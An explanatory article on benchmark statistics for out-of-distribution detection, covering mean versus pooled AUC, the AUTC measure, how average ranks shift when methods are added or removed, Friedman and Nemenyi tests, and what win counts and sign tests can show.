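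A mean AUC counts a one-point difference equally on every dataset, and this can decide a comparison. Suppose method A scores 99 and 70 on two datasets, and method B scores 98 and 71.5. B has the higher mean, 84.75 against 84.5. But A's error (100 minus AUC) is half of B's on the first dataset, while B's is only 5% lower than A's on the second. Comparing the methods by relative error would therefore favour A.

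Small AUC gains near 100 can matter in practice. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN cut FPR@95 by about 30 points compared with MSP, but that improvement would add less than half a point to a mean AUC over eight columns. The first OpenOOD paper treats a gain from 99.2 to 99.4 as having little value, although it removes a quarter of the remaining mistakes. That judgment may still be right, because a method can make such a gain by picking up on quirks of one easy dataset.

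A dataset also contributes little to a comparison of means when it is saturated, meaning that nearly every method scores close to the maximum. If all methods score between 98 and 100 on a dataset, they differ by at most two points there, and harder datasets decide the order. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) describes saturation on MVTec AD, a standard test of finding defects in photographs of manufactured objects, where AUCs are approaching 100. These AUCs are computed over individual pixels, and they often hide serious weaknesses in locating the defects.

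### Averaging AUCs and pooling the scores

A researcher can also put the scores from all the datasets in one list and compute a single AUC. This pooled AUC can be very different from the mean of the separate AUCs.

Suppose one detector runs on two dataset pairs, each with its own ID inputs:

| Dataset pair | ID scores | OOD scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 100 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 | 100 |
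| A and B pooled | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 75 |

The mean AUC is 100, but no single threshold separates ID from OOD inputs in both datasets. A threshold of 0.3 flags every OOD input but also both ID inputs in B. A threshold of 0.8 flags no ID inputs but misses both OOD inputs in A.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in medical prediction, gives a formula that explains the 75. A pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs within and between groups, each weighted by its share of all the pairs. The example has four comparisons of equal size. A's OOD inputs always score above A's ID inputs, and B's OOD inputs always score above both A's and B's ID inputs, so three of the AUCs are 100. A's OOD inputs always score below B's ID inputs, so the fourth is 0.

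The problem can't arise in this form if all the OOD datasets share one set of ID inputs and one classifier. If every OOD image scores above all the ID inputs, a threshold just above the highest ID score separates every OOD dataset from them. Sharing the ID inputs and classifier also makes the pooled AUC exactly the mean of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of images in each OOD dataset. In OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet, SSB-hard is more than eight times the size of NINCO, so pooling the images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight, while averaging the two AUCs gives it half.

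Pooling scores from different classifiers is riskier. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, split a text dataset into four parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other three. The AUCs were 96, 91, 94 and 87, an average of 92, but the AUC of the pooled scores was 80. Each classifier ranked its own documents well, but two of the four gave scores on noticeably different scales from the others. Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the AUCs unless the researcher wants to penalize such mismatches. They also found that WEKA, a widely used software package, pooled the scores in one of its interfaces and averaged the AUCs in another.

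A pooled AUC can also overstate how well a detector works. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors meant to predict when a language model working on a software task will fail. In its opening example, a model attempts two tasks ten times each, failing once on the easy task and nine times on the hard one. A predictor that gives every easy run a score of 0.1 and every hard run 0.9 has a pooled AUC of 90. Within each task its AUC is 50, because all ten runs get the same score, so its pooled AUC is above chance only because one task is harder than the other.

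The same thing happens in their larger datasets, where over 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC compare runs from different combinations of model and task. Predictors given only each task's difficulty for each model reached a pooled AUC of up to 94.5. Within tasks, early warning systems that monitored the run reached an AUC of only 50 to 55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile at an AUC of around 84 to 93.

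Medical images raise a similar concern. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) shows mathematically how the AUC on combined datasets can exceed the AUC on each one if an image's source helps predict its label. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) separates these effects by calculating AUC from the same scores over all pairs of video frames, over pairs from the same category of anomaly, and over pairs from the same video.

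For OpenOOD's four ID datasets, averaging makes more sense than pooling because each dataset has its own classifier, and an engineer could give each classifier its own threshold. The mean describes detectors fitted to their ID data, and it doesn't carry over to new settings. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this with surveillance videos. Detectors fitted to normal footage from the dataset they were tested on had a mean AUC of 70.4. When Rashidi fitted them to one dataset and tested them on another, the mean was 49.9, no better than guessing.

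### The argument for a single threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to evaluating each OOD dataset separately because a detector in use has to apply one threshold to every input. In their ODIN example, the average AUC on Tiny ImageNet and house numbers is high, at 94.5, but at a single threshold ODIN missed about half of the house numbers.

The mean of 94.5 is a valid AUC for an equal mix of the two OOD datasets, because both are compared with the same ID images, but it doesn't show that most of the misses come from one dataset. Averaging is a bigger problem for FPR@95 when OOD inputs are the positives. Catching 95% of the house numbers takes a much lower threshold than catching 95% of the Tiny ImageNet images, so the average of the two FPR@95 figures doesn't describe a detector run at a single threshold. When ID inputs are the positives, the threshold depends only on the ID data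 and is the same for every OOD dataset.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use nine made-up detectors, in groups with equal AUCs. The detectors also differ in how far apart their ID and OOD scores lie. If the gap is narrow, a small error in the threshold can cause many misclassifications, even if the detector ranks every pair correctly.

They proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure this separation. The calculation has three steps:

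1. Rescale the scores so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Plot the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of OOD inputs missed) against the threshold.
3. Average the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

There is a shortcut. An ID input with a rescaled score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the area for ID inputs. The area under the false positive curve is therefore the mean ID score. By the same reasoning, the area under the false negative curve is 1 minus the mean OOD score, which gives:

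AUTC = (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)) / 2

AUTC thus depends only on the distance between the average ID and OOD scores after rescaling. The *AUTC* example in the documentation of pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, has two made-up detectors, each with an AUC of 100. For the first, the ID scores lie between 0 and 1 and the OOD scores between 2 and 3, and the AUTC is 0.165. For the second, the OOD scores lie between 10 and 11, and the AUTC is 0.045.

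The same example shows a weakness of AUTC, which is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 8 to every score of 2 or more turns the first detector into the second. The inputs stay in the same order, and an engineer who moved the threshold to match would flag the same ones, yet AUTC improves by more than two thirds. Comparing two methods by AUTC therefore partly compares the scales their designers chose for the scores.

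Rescaling also makes AUTC sensitive to extreme values. The eight images used earlier to explain the ROC curve have an AUC of 84.4 and an AUTC of 0.30. Adding an OOD image with a score of 8.1 raises the AUC to 87.5 because the detector ranks it above every ID image. But the AUTC gets worse, rising to 0.39, because rescaling now squeezes the other eight scores into the bottom tenth of the scale.

AUTC is also limited by design. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* that it measures only how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs, not whether the classifier labels the ID inputs correctly. They wanted to judge both abilities in a system that monitors welding, so they used a score of their own.

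Other recent work has mostly kept the older measures. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses AUC as its main measure and adds FPR@95 and AUPR. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) still describes AUC as the measure that OOD benchmarks report. *Bounded AUKS* comes closest to the idea behind AUTC. It criticizes AUC for giving no guidance on thresholds, and proposes a measure that reaches its best value only if every normal input scores 0 and every anomalous one scores 1, which is also when AUTC reaches 0.

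The practical problem that led to AUTC remains. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on a new kind of text. One detector separated human from AI writing very well, but its default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong for the new texts. Choosing the best threshold on the test texts would give an unrealistically good result, so the paper suggests setting it beforehand on ID validation data. Researchers can do the same in OOD detection and report the share of inputs missed on each OOD dataset, which requires no rescaling of the scores.

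## How does average rank work, and why can adding a method change it?

Average rank uses only the order of the methods within each column of the results matrix and ignores the size of AUC differences, so every column has the same influence. The drawback is that a method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the table. Adding or removing one method can reverse the order of two others whose AUCs haven't changed.

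### From AUCs to average ranks

A method's rank in a column is 1 plus the number of methods with a higher AUC, plus ½ for every other method with the same AUC. Tied methods therefore each get the average of the places they occupy. In an example from Demšar, four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, all have an AUC of 1.000 on one dataset. They occupy places 1 to 4, so each gets a rank of 2.5.

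The five-method example from Zhang and colleagues has no ties, and its AUCs turn into these ranks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempScale | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.625 |
| RMDS | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
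| VIM | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| EBO | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| MSP | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.875 |

TempScale has the best average rank, although RMDS has the highest mean AUC. VIM ranks at the top on some datasets and at the bottom on others, and it ties with RMDS on average rank.

Without TempScale, the average ranks of the other four methods are 2.125 for RMDS, 2.375 for VIM, 2.625 for EBO and 2.875 for MSP, which gives RMDS a clear lead over VIM. Adding TempScale removes that lead, although it adds no information about how RMDS compares with VIM.

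### Average rank as a sum of losses

In any one column, a method's rank is 1 plus the number of methods it loses to. Adding up these losses one opponent at a time, instead of one column at a time, gives the same total. Average rank is therefore:

average rank of A = 1 + the sum of A's loss rates against every other method

A's loss rate against B is the share of columns in which B scores higher, with ties counting half. For the example, the number of columns lost out of eight is:

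| Method | Lost to TempScale | Lost to RMDS | Lost to VIM | Lost to EBO | Lost to MSP | Total | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempScale | – | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 1 + 13/8 = 2.625 |
| RMDS | 5 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 1 + 14/8 = 2.75 |
| VIM | 3 | 5 | – | 3 | 3 | 14 | 1 + 14/8 = 2.75 |
| EBO | 3 | 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 16 | 1 + 16/8 = 3.0 |
| MSP | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 23 | 1 + 23/8 = 3.875 |

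Adding a method adds one column of losses to this table. When TempScale is added, RMDS loses to it five times and VIM loses three times, so RMDS's average rank gets worse by 5/8 and VIM's by 3/8. The difference of 0.25 equals the lead RMDS had over VIM, so the two methods are now tied.

A new method changes the order only if the existing methods lose to it at different rates. KNN, for example, beats each of the five methods in exactly five columns, so adding it would make all five average ranks worse by 0.625 and leave their order the same.

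TempScale comes first in the table because it beats MSP in all eight columns, even though it loses to both VIM and EBO in five of them. If MSP is removed, RMDS and VIM share first place with an average rank of 2.375, and TempScale drops to joint last with EBO at 2.625. TempScale is MSP with the logits divided by a constant, so its eight wins over MSP are good evidence that the constant helps, but little evidence about whether TempScale is better than RMDS or VIM.

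Some leaderboards report a mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons a method wins against each opponent, averaged over all opponents. With k methods, this equals (k − average rank)/(k − 1), so it ranks the methods in the same order and has the same weakness. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in HELM MMLU, which tests language models on 57 academic subjects. They took the 15 most accurate models on high school world history and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth.

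They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, just behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it added a loss on time only to Claude-3-Opus. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. These reversals violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Arrow's theorem on voting.

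### The Friedman test

To judge whether differences in average rank could be due to chance, Demšar recommended the Friedman test followed by a pairwise test. The Friedman test starts from the assumption that all k methods are equally good, which makes every order equally likely in every column. Each average rank should then be close to (k+1)/2, the middle of the scale. With N columns, the test measures how far the average ranks spread around that middle:

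χ² = 12N / (k(k+1)) × (sum of the squared average ranks − k(k+1)²/4)

If all the average ranks are equal, χ² is 0. In the five-method example, the squared average ranks add up to 46.03. Subtracting 45 and multiplying by 3.2 gives a χ² of 3.3. It would have to exceed about 9.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test gives no evidence that the five methods differ.

Demšar prefers a correction by Iman and Davenport because the original test is too cautious:

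F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

This gives 0.80, below the critical value of about 2.7, so the conclusion is the same. The example also breaks the test's assumption that the columns are independent, because the ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K columns use the same OOD datasets.

As an example, Demšar compared the AUCs of four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. The versions differed in which of two settings, m and cf, they tuned. The average ranks were 1.964 with both tuned, 2.000 with only m tuned, 2.893 with only cf tuned and 3.143 with neither tuned. F was 3.69, above the critical value of 2.85, so at least some of the versions probably differ, but the Friedman test doesn't show which ones.

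### The critical difference and its diagram

The Nemenyi test compares pairs of methods. It calls two methods significantly different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k+1) / 6N)

The square root is a standard error. If every order is equally likely, the difference between two methods' ranks in one column has a variance of k(k+1)/6, and averaging over N independent columns divides that by N. The multiplier q is the number of standard errors the gap must reach. At the 5% level it is 1.960 for two methods and 2.728 for five, because more methods mean more pairs to compare and so more chances of a false finding. The critical difference therefore grows slightly faster than the number of methods, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of datasets.

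For k = 4 versions of C4.5 and N = 14 datasets, the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap between average ranks is 1.179, so no pair differs significantly under the Nemenyi test, although the Friedman test had detected a difference. Demšar notes that this sometimes happens because the Nemenyi test is less powerful. At the 10% level, the critical difference is 1.12, and the untuned version is significantly worse than the two best versions.

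Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which marks each method's average rank on a horizontal scale, usually with the best on the right. A short bar shows the length of the critical difference, and thick lines join groups of methods that the test can't separate. Two methods differ significantly only if no single line joins them. In the C4.5 example at the 10% level, one line joins the version with only cf tuned to the untuned version, and another joins it to the two best. Demšar warns against concluding that it is equivalent to both, since the data aren't sufficient to show which group it belongs to.

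For the OOD example, k is 5 and N is 8, which gives a critical difference of about 2.16. The largest gap, between TempScale and MSP, is 1.25, so one line would join all five methods. If the average ranks stayed the same, it would take 24 columns for that gap to become significant, and nearly 2,400 for TempScale's lead of 0.125 over RMDS.

Large comparisons have the same difficulty, even with many more datasets. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 45 anomaly detectors on 47 datasets in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*. Their method, TCCM, had the best average rank on both AUC (5.7) and AUPR (5.8). With this many methods and datasets, the Nemenyi test has a critical difference of about 10.7 ranks, so it can't separate TCCM from detectors with average ranks as high as 16.

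*NeuCoReClass AD* (2025), which introduces an anomaly detector for time series, reports the same problem. Its tests separate the best methods from the worst but show no significant differences among the best. The paper attributes this to the number of methods, since 5 methods make 10 pairs and 45 make 990. Adding enough datasets to compensate would take too much computing.

Critical difference diagrams are still in use. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) compares detectors that monitor a data stream for changes and draws a separate diagram for each measure. The detector ADWIN ranks first for sensitivity but is among the most prone to false alarms. A single average over all the measures could have hidden this difference.

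Such tests are rare in OOD detection, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use them in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* to avoid naming a single winner. They run the Friedman test separately for each type of network and each level of difficulty, then compare pairs of detectors with Conover's procedure. They report the group of detectors they can't distinguish from the one with the best average rank.

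The pairwise comparisons aren't adjusted for the number of pairs, which makes significant differences easier to find and the top groups smaller. With an adjustment, every top group would keep its current detectors and might gain more. Inclusion in a top group is therefore more secure evidence than exclusion.

### Significance that depends on the other methods

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, argue that researchers should stop using tests like Nemenyi's. Their first example compares two made-up classifiers, A and B, on 20 datasets. B has 80% accuracy on the first ten datasets and 50% on the other ten, while A has the reverse. They have the same mean accuracy and ten wins each, so they are evenly matched when compared only with each other.

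Then three more classifiers, C, D and E, join the comparison:

| Datasets | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 50 (5th) | 80 (1st) | 55 (4th) | 60 (3rd) | 65 (2nd) |
| Last ten | 80 (3rd) | 50 (4th) | 45 (5th) | 85 (2nd) | 90 (1st) |
| Average rank | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The gap between A and B is now 1.5, which exceeds the critical value of 1.4, so the difference is statistically significant. D and E beat A on every dataset but beat B on only ten. C beats A on ten datasets and never beats B. These results account for the whole gap, because A and B still beat each other equally often.

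In another of their examples, adding methods hides a real difference. B is better than A by an average of 1.5 units, and each method's score varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 1. On 20 datasets, a test that counts B's wins over A has a power of 94%, meaning a 94% chance of detecting the difference. With three much better methods in the pool, the test based on average ranks has a power of only 4.6%.

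The formula explains this collapse. C, D and E nearly always take the first three places, which leaves A and B in fourth and fifth, so their average ranks can differ by at most about 1. But the formula's standard error is calculated as if all five methods were equally likely to take any place, which makes it √5 times as large as for two methods. Even without correcting for the number of pairs, the gap must reach 0.98 to be significant, so B has to beat A on all 20 datasets. B has a probability of about 0.86 of winning on any one dataset, so its probability of winning on all 20 is less than 0.05.

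The same effect appears in the OOD example. TempScale beats MSP in all eight columns, but their average ranks differ by less than the critical difference for five methods.

Benavoli and colleagues also tested real classifiers, using results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They looked at one pair, naive Bayes and an improved version called hidden naive Bayes, and added different sets of the other five classifiers to the pool. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten possible pools with two added classifiers, nine of the ten with three, and three of the five with four.

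They also object that the pairwise test can produce too many false findings. The test limits the chance of a false finding to 5% if all the methods are equally good. If one method differs and the rest are equal, the chance of a false finding among the equal ones can exceed 5%. Researchers normally run the pairwise test only after the Friedman test has rejected the assumption that all the methods are equal, which is the assumption the 5% guarantee depends on.

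Benavoli and colleagues instead recommend tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For the two naive Bayes classifiers, this test gives the same strong result in every pool.

### Listing weaker versions of one's own method

Benavoli and colleagues credit a reviewer with showing how the effect can arise in an ordinary paper. Authors often include simpler versions of their new method to show what each part contributes. These variants tend to do well on the same datasets as the full method, but a little worse.

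Suppose a new method and an existing rival each win ten of 20 datasets. Where the new method wins, its variants also beat the rival. Where the rival wins, it beats all of them. The new method then ranks first on ten datasets and second on ten, however many variants there are. The rival ranks first on ten datasets and last on the other ten, and each extra variant pushes that last place further down:

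| Variants included | Average rank, new method | Average rank, rival | Gap | Nemenyi critical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.69 |

Adding three variants to the comparison turns an exact tie between the new method and its rival into a significant win for the new method. The new method then has the better average rank as long as it beats the rival on more than one dataset in five.

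This is an extreme case, because real variants don't always move together, but similar methods can still have this effect. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) shows this with published accuracies of time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. In one pool, InceptionTime had a better average rank than DrCIF, but the difference was not significant. The pool also contained ResNet, a neural network like InceptionTime but weaker. Replacing ResNet with STSF, which uses the same general approach as DrCIF but is weaker, moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime and made the difference significant.

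In their second experiment, they made a weaker DrCIF and a weaker TS-CHIEF (another strong classifier) by averaging each one's accuracies with those of a poorer method. With the weakened TS-CHIEF in the pool, TS-CHIEF ranked ahead of DrCIF, but again the difference was not significant. With the weakened DrCIF in the pool instead, DrCIF ranked significantly ahead of TS-CHIEF.

The change in significance had a different cause from the change in order. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, as advised, so the p-value for a pair did not depend on the other methods in the pool. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the two methods were equally good.) But they also applied the Holm correction, a common way to limit false findings when testing many pairs, and its threshold for one pair depends on the other pairs.

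Five methods make ten pairs, so Holm's procedure compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A p-value of 0.007 fails if it is the smallest, because 0.05/10 is 0.005. If four smaller p-values have already passed, the threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, and it passes. Adding a weakened copy of a method can easily produce a very small p-value, since the original beats it on nearly every dataset.

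To see how often this matters, they fixed four strong classifiers and added every possible set of four from 19 others, 3,876 sets in all. Four patterns of significance appeared among the fixed four, and even the most common covered fewer than half of the sets. An author who wants to find no difference can also add methods, which makes the threshold stricter, until a new method is "not significantly" worse than the best existing one.

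Testing variants is legitimate and can show which part of a method matters, but including them in the same ranking as rival methods causes problems. A reader who has the full results matrix can recompute the average ranks with only one version of each method. In the OOD example, that means dropping either MSP or TempScale. TempScale leads when both are included, but RMDS comes first if TempScale is dropped and ties with VIM for first if MSP is dropped.

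### Ranks ignore the size of a win

Average rank ignores the size of a win, so EBO gets full credit for beating TempScale by 0.01 points on CIFAR-100 near-OOD and by 0.04 on ImageNet-200 far-OOD. If TempScale's AUC were 0.05 points higher on both, its average rank would improve from 2.625 to 2.375 and EBO's would worsen from 3.0 to 3.25. By contrast, VIM's lead over EBO on ImageNet-1K far-OOD could grow from 3 points to 10 without changing any rank.

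Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe a choice between two methods, one of which has a 90% chance of losing by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of winning by a lot. Many people would choose that method, but average rank strongly favours the other. Suppose the method that usually loses does so by 0.1 AUC points on nine datasets and wins by 20 points on the tenth. Its mean AUC is 1.9 points higher than its rival's, but its average rank is worse, at 1.9 against 1.1.

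Average rank also treats every step in the ranking equally. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that the gap between first and fifth place counts the same as the gap between 21st and 25th. In a large comparison, several methods with nearly identical scores can rank between two others, so a small difference in AUC can become a gap of many ranks.

### The case for ranks

Ranks ignore the size of AUC differences, which is also the main argument for using them. Comparing ranks requires only that a higher AUC is better on each dataset, not that a point of AUC is worth the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet-1K. Demšar considered average ranks a fair comparison even without a statistical test.

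Outliers also have limited influence on average rank. With five methods and eight columns, a single column can move a method's average rank by at most half a place. ASH's poor CIFAR-10 results pull its mean below those of all five methods, but if it joins them, its average rank is 3.5, tied with EBO for fourth place. If its AUC fell to 50 in both CIFAR-10 columns, its mean would drop by another 6.7 points, but its average rank would stay at 3.5. As with the mean, whether this insensitivity to outliers is an advantage depends on whether the detector has to work on CIFAR-10.

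Discarding the sizes of the differences between scores doesn't necessarily make a test less sensitive. The usual alternative to the Friedman test is analysis of variance, which compares means and assumes, among other things, that the scores are normally distributed. Friedman compared the two tests on 56 problems in 1940, and Demšar reports that they mostly agreed. Only Friedman's test found a significant difference in four cases, and only analysis of variance did in two. In Demšar's own experiments with real classifiers, the Friedman test detected differences more often than analysis of variance when the classifiers were similar.

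These advantages don't require every method to influence every comparison. When only two methods are ranked, average rank gives the same information as a count of wins between them, and adding a third method doesn't change that count. Average rank depends on the pool of methods because it adds up results against different opponents to get one overall order. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues avoid this dependence in their alternative, the Multiple Comparison Matrix, by ordering methods by mean score, but this brings back the question of whether scores on different datasets share a scale.

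## How many datasets must a method win before the count means anything?

A method compared with one rival chosen in advance has to win on about 10 of 12 datasets, or 13 of 16, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Outright wins, where a method beats every other method on a dataset, have no such fixed threshold, because the number expected by luck depends on how many methods are compared and how many of them are good enough to win. Papers report both kinds of win, and some count top-three places or statistically significant wins instead.

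### Different counts, different leaders

The five methods from Zhang and colleagues have these counts over the eight columns:

| Method | Outright wins | Outright wins without TempScale | Top-three places | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIM | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| RMDS | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| TempScale | 2 | – | 6 | 0 |
| EBO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MSP | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

VIM has the most outright wins, but it also comes last in three columns, as often as MSP does. The count includes only outright first places, so VIM would still have the most wins even if its AUC in those three columns fell to 50.

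A top-three count gives credit for second and third places, and TempScale leads on it. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and the count gives little information when few methods are compared. If all five methods were equally good, each would finish in the top three in 4.8 of the eight columns on average, and four of the five have counts within about one of that.

Pairwise wins don't depend on the other methods in the pool, but they may not produce an overall order. RMDS beats VIM in five of the eight columns, VIM beats TempScale in five, and TempScale beats RMDS in five. Each of the three would therefore win in a paper that compared it only with the method it beats.

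A pairwise win also depends on how well the researcher set up the rival detector. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* gives four older detectors, including VIM and KNN, the settings that work best on the test sets, so poor tuning of those settings can't explain a new method's win over them.

The same paper runs every older detector itself instead of copying published figures. Its far-OOD results for six detectors were 0.13 to 1.30 points lower than those in OpenOOD v1.5, probably because the far-OOD test sets differed. In the five-method example, four of the eight outright wins are by 0.4 points or less, so mixing figures from two such sources could easily change the winner.

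### How similar methods divide wins

TempScale is a small change to MSP, so the two tend to do well on the same data. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, TempScale comes first and MSP second. Without TempScale in the comparison, MSP gets that win, and RMDS gets TempScale's other win, on ImageNet-1K near-OOD. RMDS then ties with VIM at three wins each.

EBO's only win is just as fragile, because it disappears if we add MLS, another method in the full OpenOOD table, to the pool. MLS uses the highest logit as its score, and EBO uses a smoothed version of the same quantity. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, MLS gets 81.05 and EBO gets 80.91.

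Adding a close variant of a method can reverse a result based on win counts, just as similar candidates can split the vote in an election. Suppose method A wins six of ten datasets and method B wins four. A researcher then adds a variant of A that does slightly better than A on three of those six datasets and slightly worse on the other three. A and the variant now have three wins each, so B leads with four, even though A and the variant each still beat B on six datasets.

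Weaker variants can distort average ranks, but they don't affect outright wins if they never come first. Strong variants take wins from the method they resemble, so an author could make a new method look better by including several good versions of its main rival.

Comparing more methods also leaves fewer wins for each. Among all 20 post-hoc methods in the OpenOOD table, VIM keeps only one of its three wins. Five methods have one win each. ASH has the most, with three, but ranks 16th and 15th in the two CIFAR-10 columns.

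### What luck alone would produce

Suppose a paper compares ten equally good methods on 12 datasets. Each method has a one-in-ten chance of winning each dataset, the results on different datasets are independent, and there are no ties. Each method then expects 1.2 wins. The chance that a particular method wins exactly w datasets is:

C(12, w) × 0.1^w × 0.9^(12 − w)

C(12, w) is the number of ways to choose w datasets out of 12. Summing the probabilities for four or more wins gives 0.026. This figure applies to a method chosen before anyone has seen the results. If the method is instead picked because it leads the finished table, the relevant figure is the probability that any of the ten methods would reach four wins, which is about one in four.

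| Wins out of 12 | A method named in advance | At least one of the ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 34% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 11% | 81% |
| 4 or more | 2.6% | 25% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A paper's new method counts as named in advance only if the authors settled its design before testing it on these datasets. If they tried several versions and kept the one with the most wins, their result is closer to the right-hand column.

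With five methods and eight columns, the same calculation gives each method 1.6 expected wins. At least one of the five would reach three wins by chance 84% of the time, so VIM's three wins are no evidence that it is better than the others.

These baselines assume that every method is equally likely to win, but many comparisons include old or weak methods that almost never come first. If only four of the ten methods can win, and those four are equally likely to, each wins three of the 12 datasets on average. The chance that a given one of them wins four or more then rises from 2.6% to 35%. Including many weak methods can therefore make an ordinary number of wins look impressive.

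A win count also means less when the datasets are not independent. If the 12 datasets were six pairs of near-duplicates, with the same winner within each pair, at least one of ten equally good methods would win at least four datasets 85% of the time.

Even a win count too high to be luck shows only that a method comes first unusually often. A method that is excellent on half the datasets and terrible on the rest will win often without being better overall.

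### The sign test for pairwise wins

Counting wins between two methods is simpler, because the chance baseline is always one half. The sign test assumes that each method is equally likely to win each dataset and asks how often a result at least as lopsided would occur. The two-sided version counts lopsided results in either direction. For ten wins out of 12, it adds the chances of 10, 11 and 12 wins and doubles the total:

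2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.039

The numbers in brackets are how many ways a method can win exactly 10, 11 and 12 datasets, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences of 12 results.

| Wins | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.070 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.008 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.146 |
| 10 of 12 | 0.039 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.077 |
| 13 of 16 | 0.021 |
| 14 of 16 | 0.004 |

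A method needs at least six datasets for even a perfect record to be significant at the 5% level, and with eight datasets it must win on all of them. TempScale's eight wins over MSP are significant if the columns are treated as independent. The three 5–3 results among RMDS, VIM and TempScale are far from significant, with p-values of 0.73.

Demšar recommends splitting ties equally between the two methods, and dropping one if the number of ties is odd. In his example, C4.5 with one setting tuned beats the untuned version on ten datasets, loses on two and ties on two, which makes 11 wins out of 14. He reports this as significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. His table of critical values is too lenient for small numbers of datasets, and also lists 12 wins out of 16 as significant.

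The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does find a significant difference in the same data. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the methods, then adds up the ranks for each method. Here the tuned version gets 93 and the untuned version 12, and the smaller total has to be 21 or less for the difference to be significant. The sign test ignores the sizes, so it misses more real differences.

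A method that really does win three datasets in four has only a 39% chance of winning at least 10 of 12, so a test that requires 10 wins will usually miss the difference. A result such as 9–3 is weak evidence that the methods differ, but it's also weak evidence that they are equal.

### Counting only significant wins

Some researchers run a statistical test on each dataset and count only the significant wins, reasoning that some wins are random and should not count. In Demšar's survey of conference papers, between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers each year did this.

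Demšar thinks counting only significant wins makes the comparison less reliable. He imagines two algorithms tested on 1,000 datasets, where A beats B every time but never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of these wins but can't plausibly explain all 1,000. A count of significant wins would still record every result as a tie.

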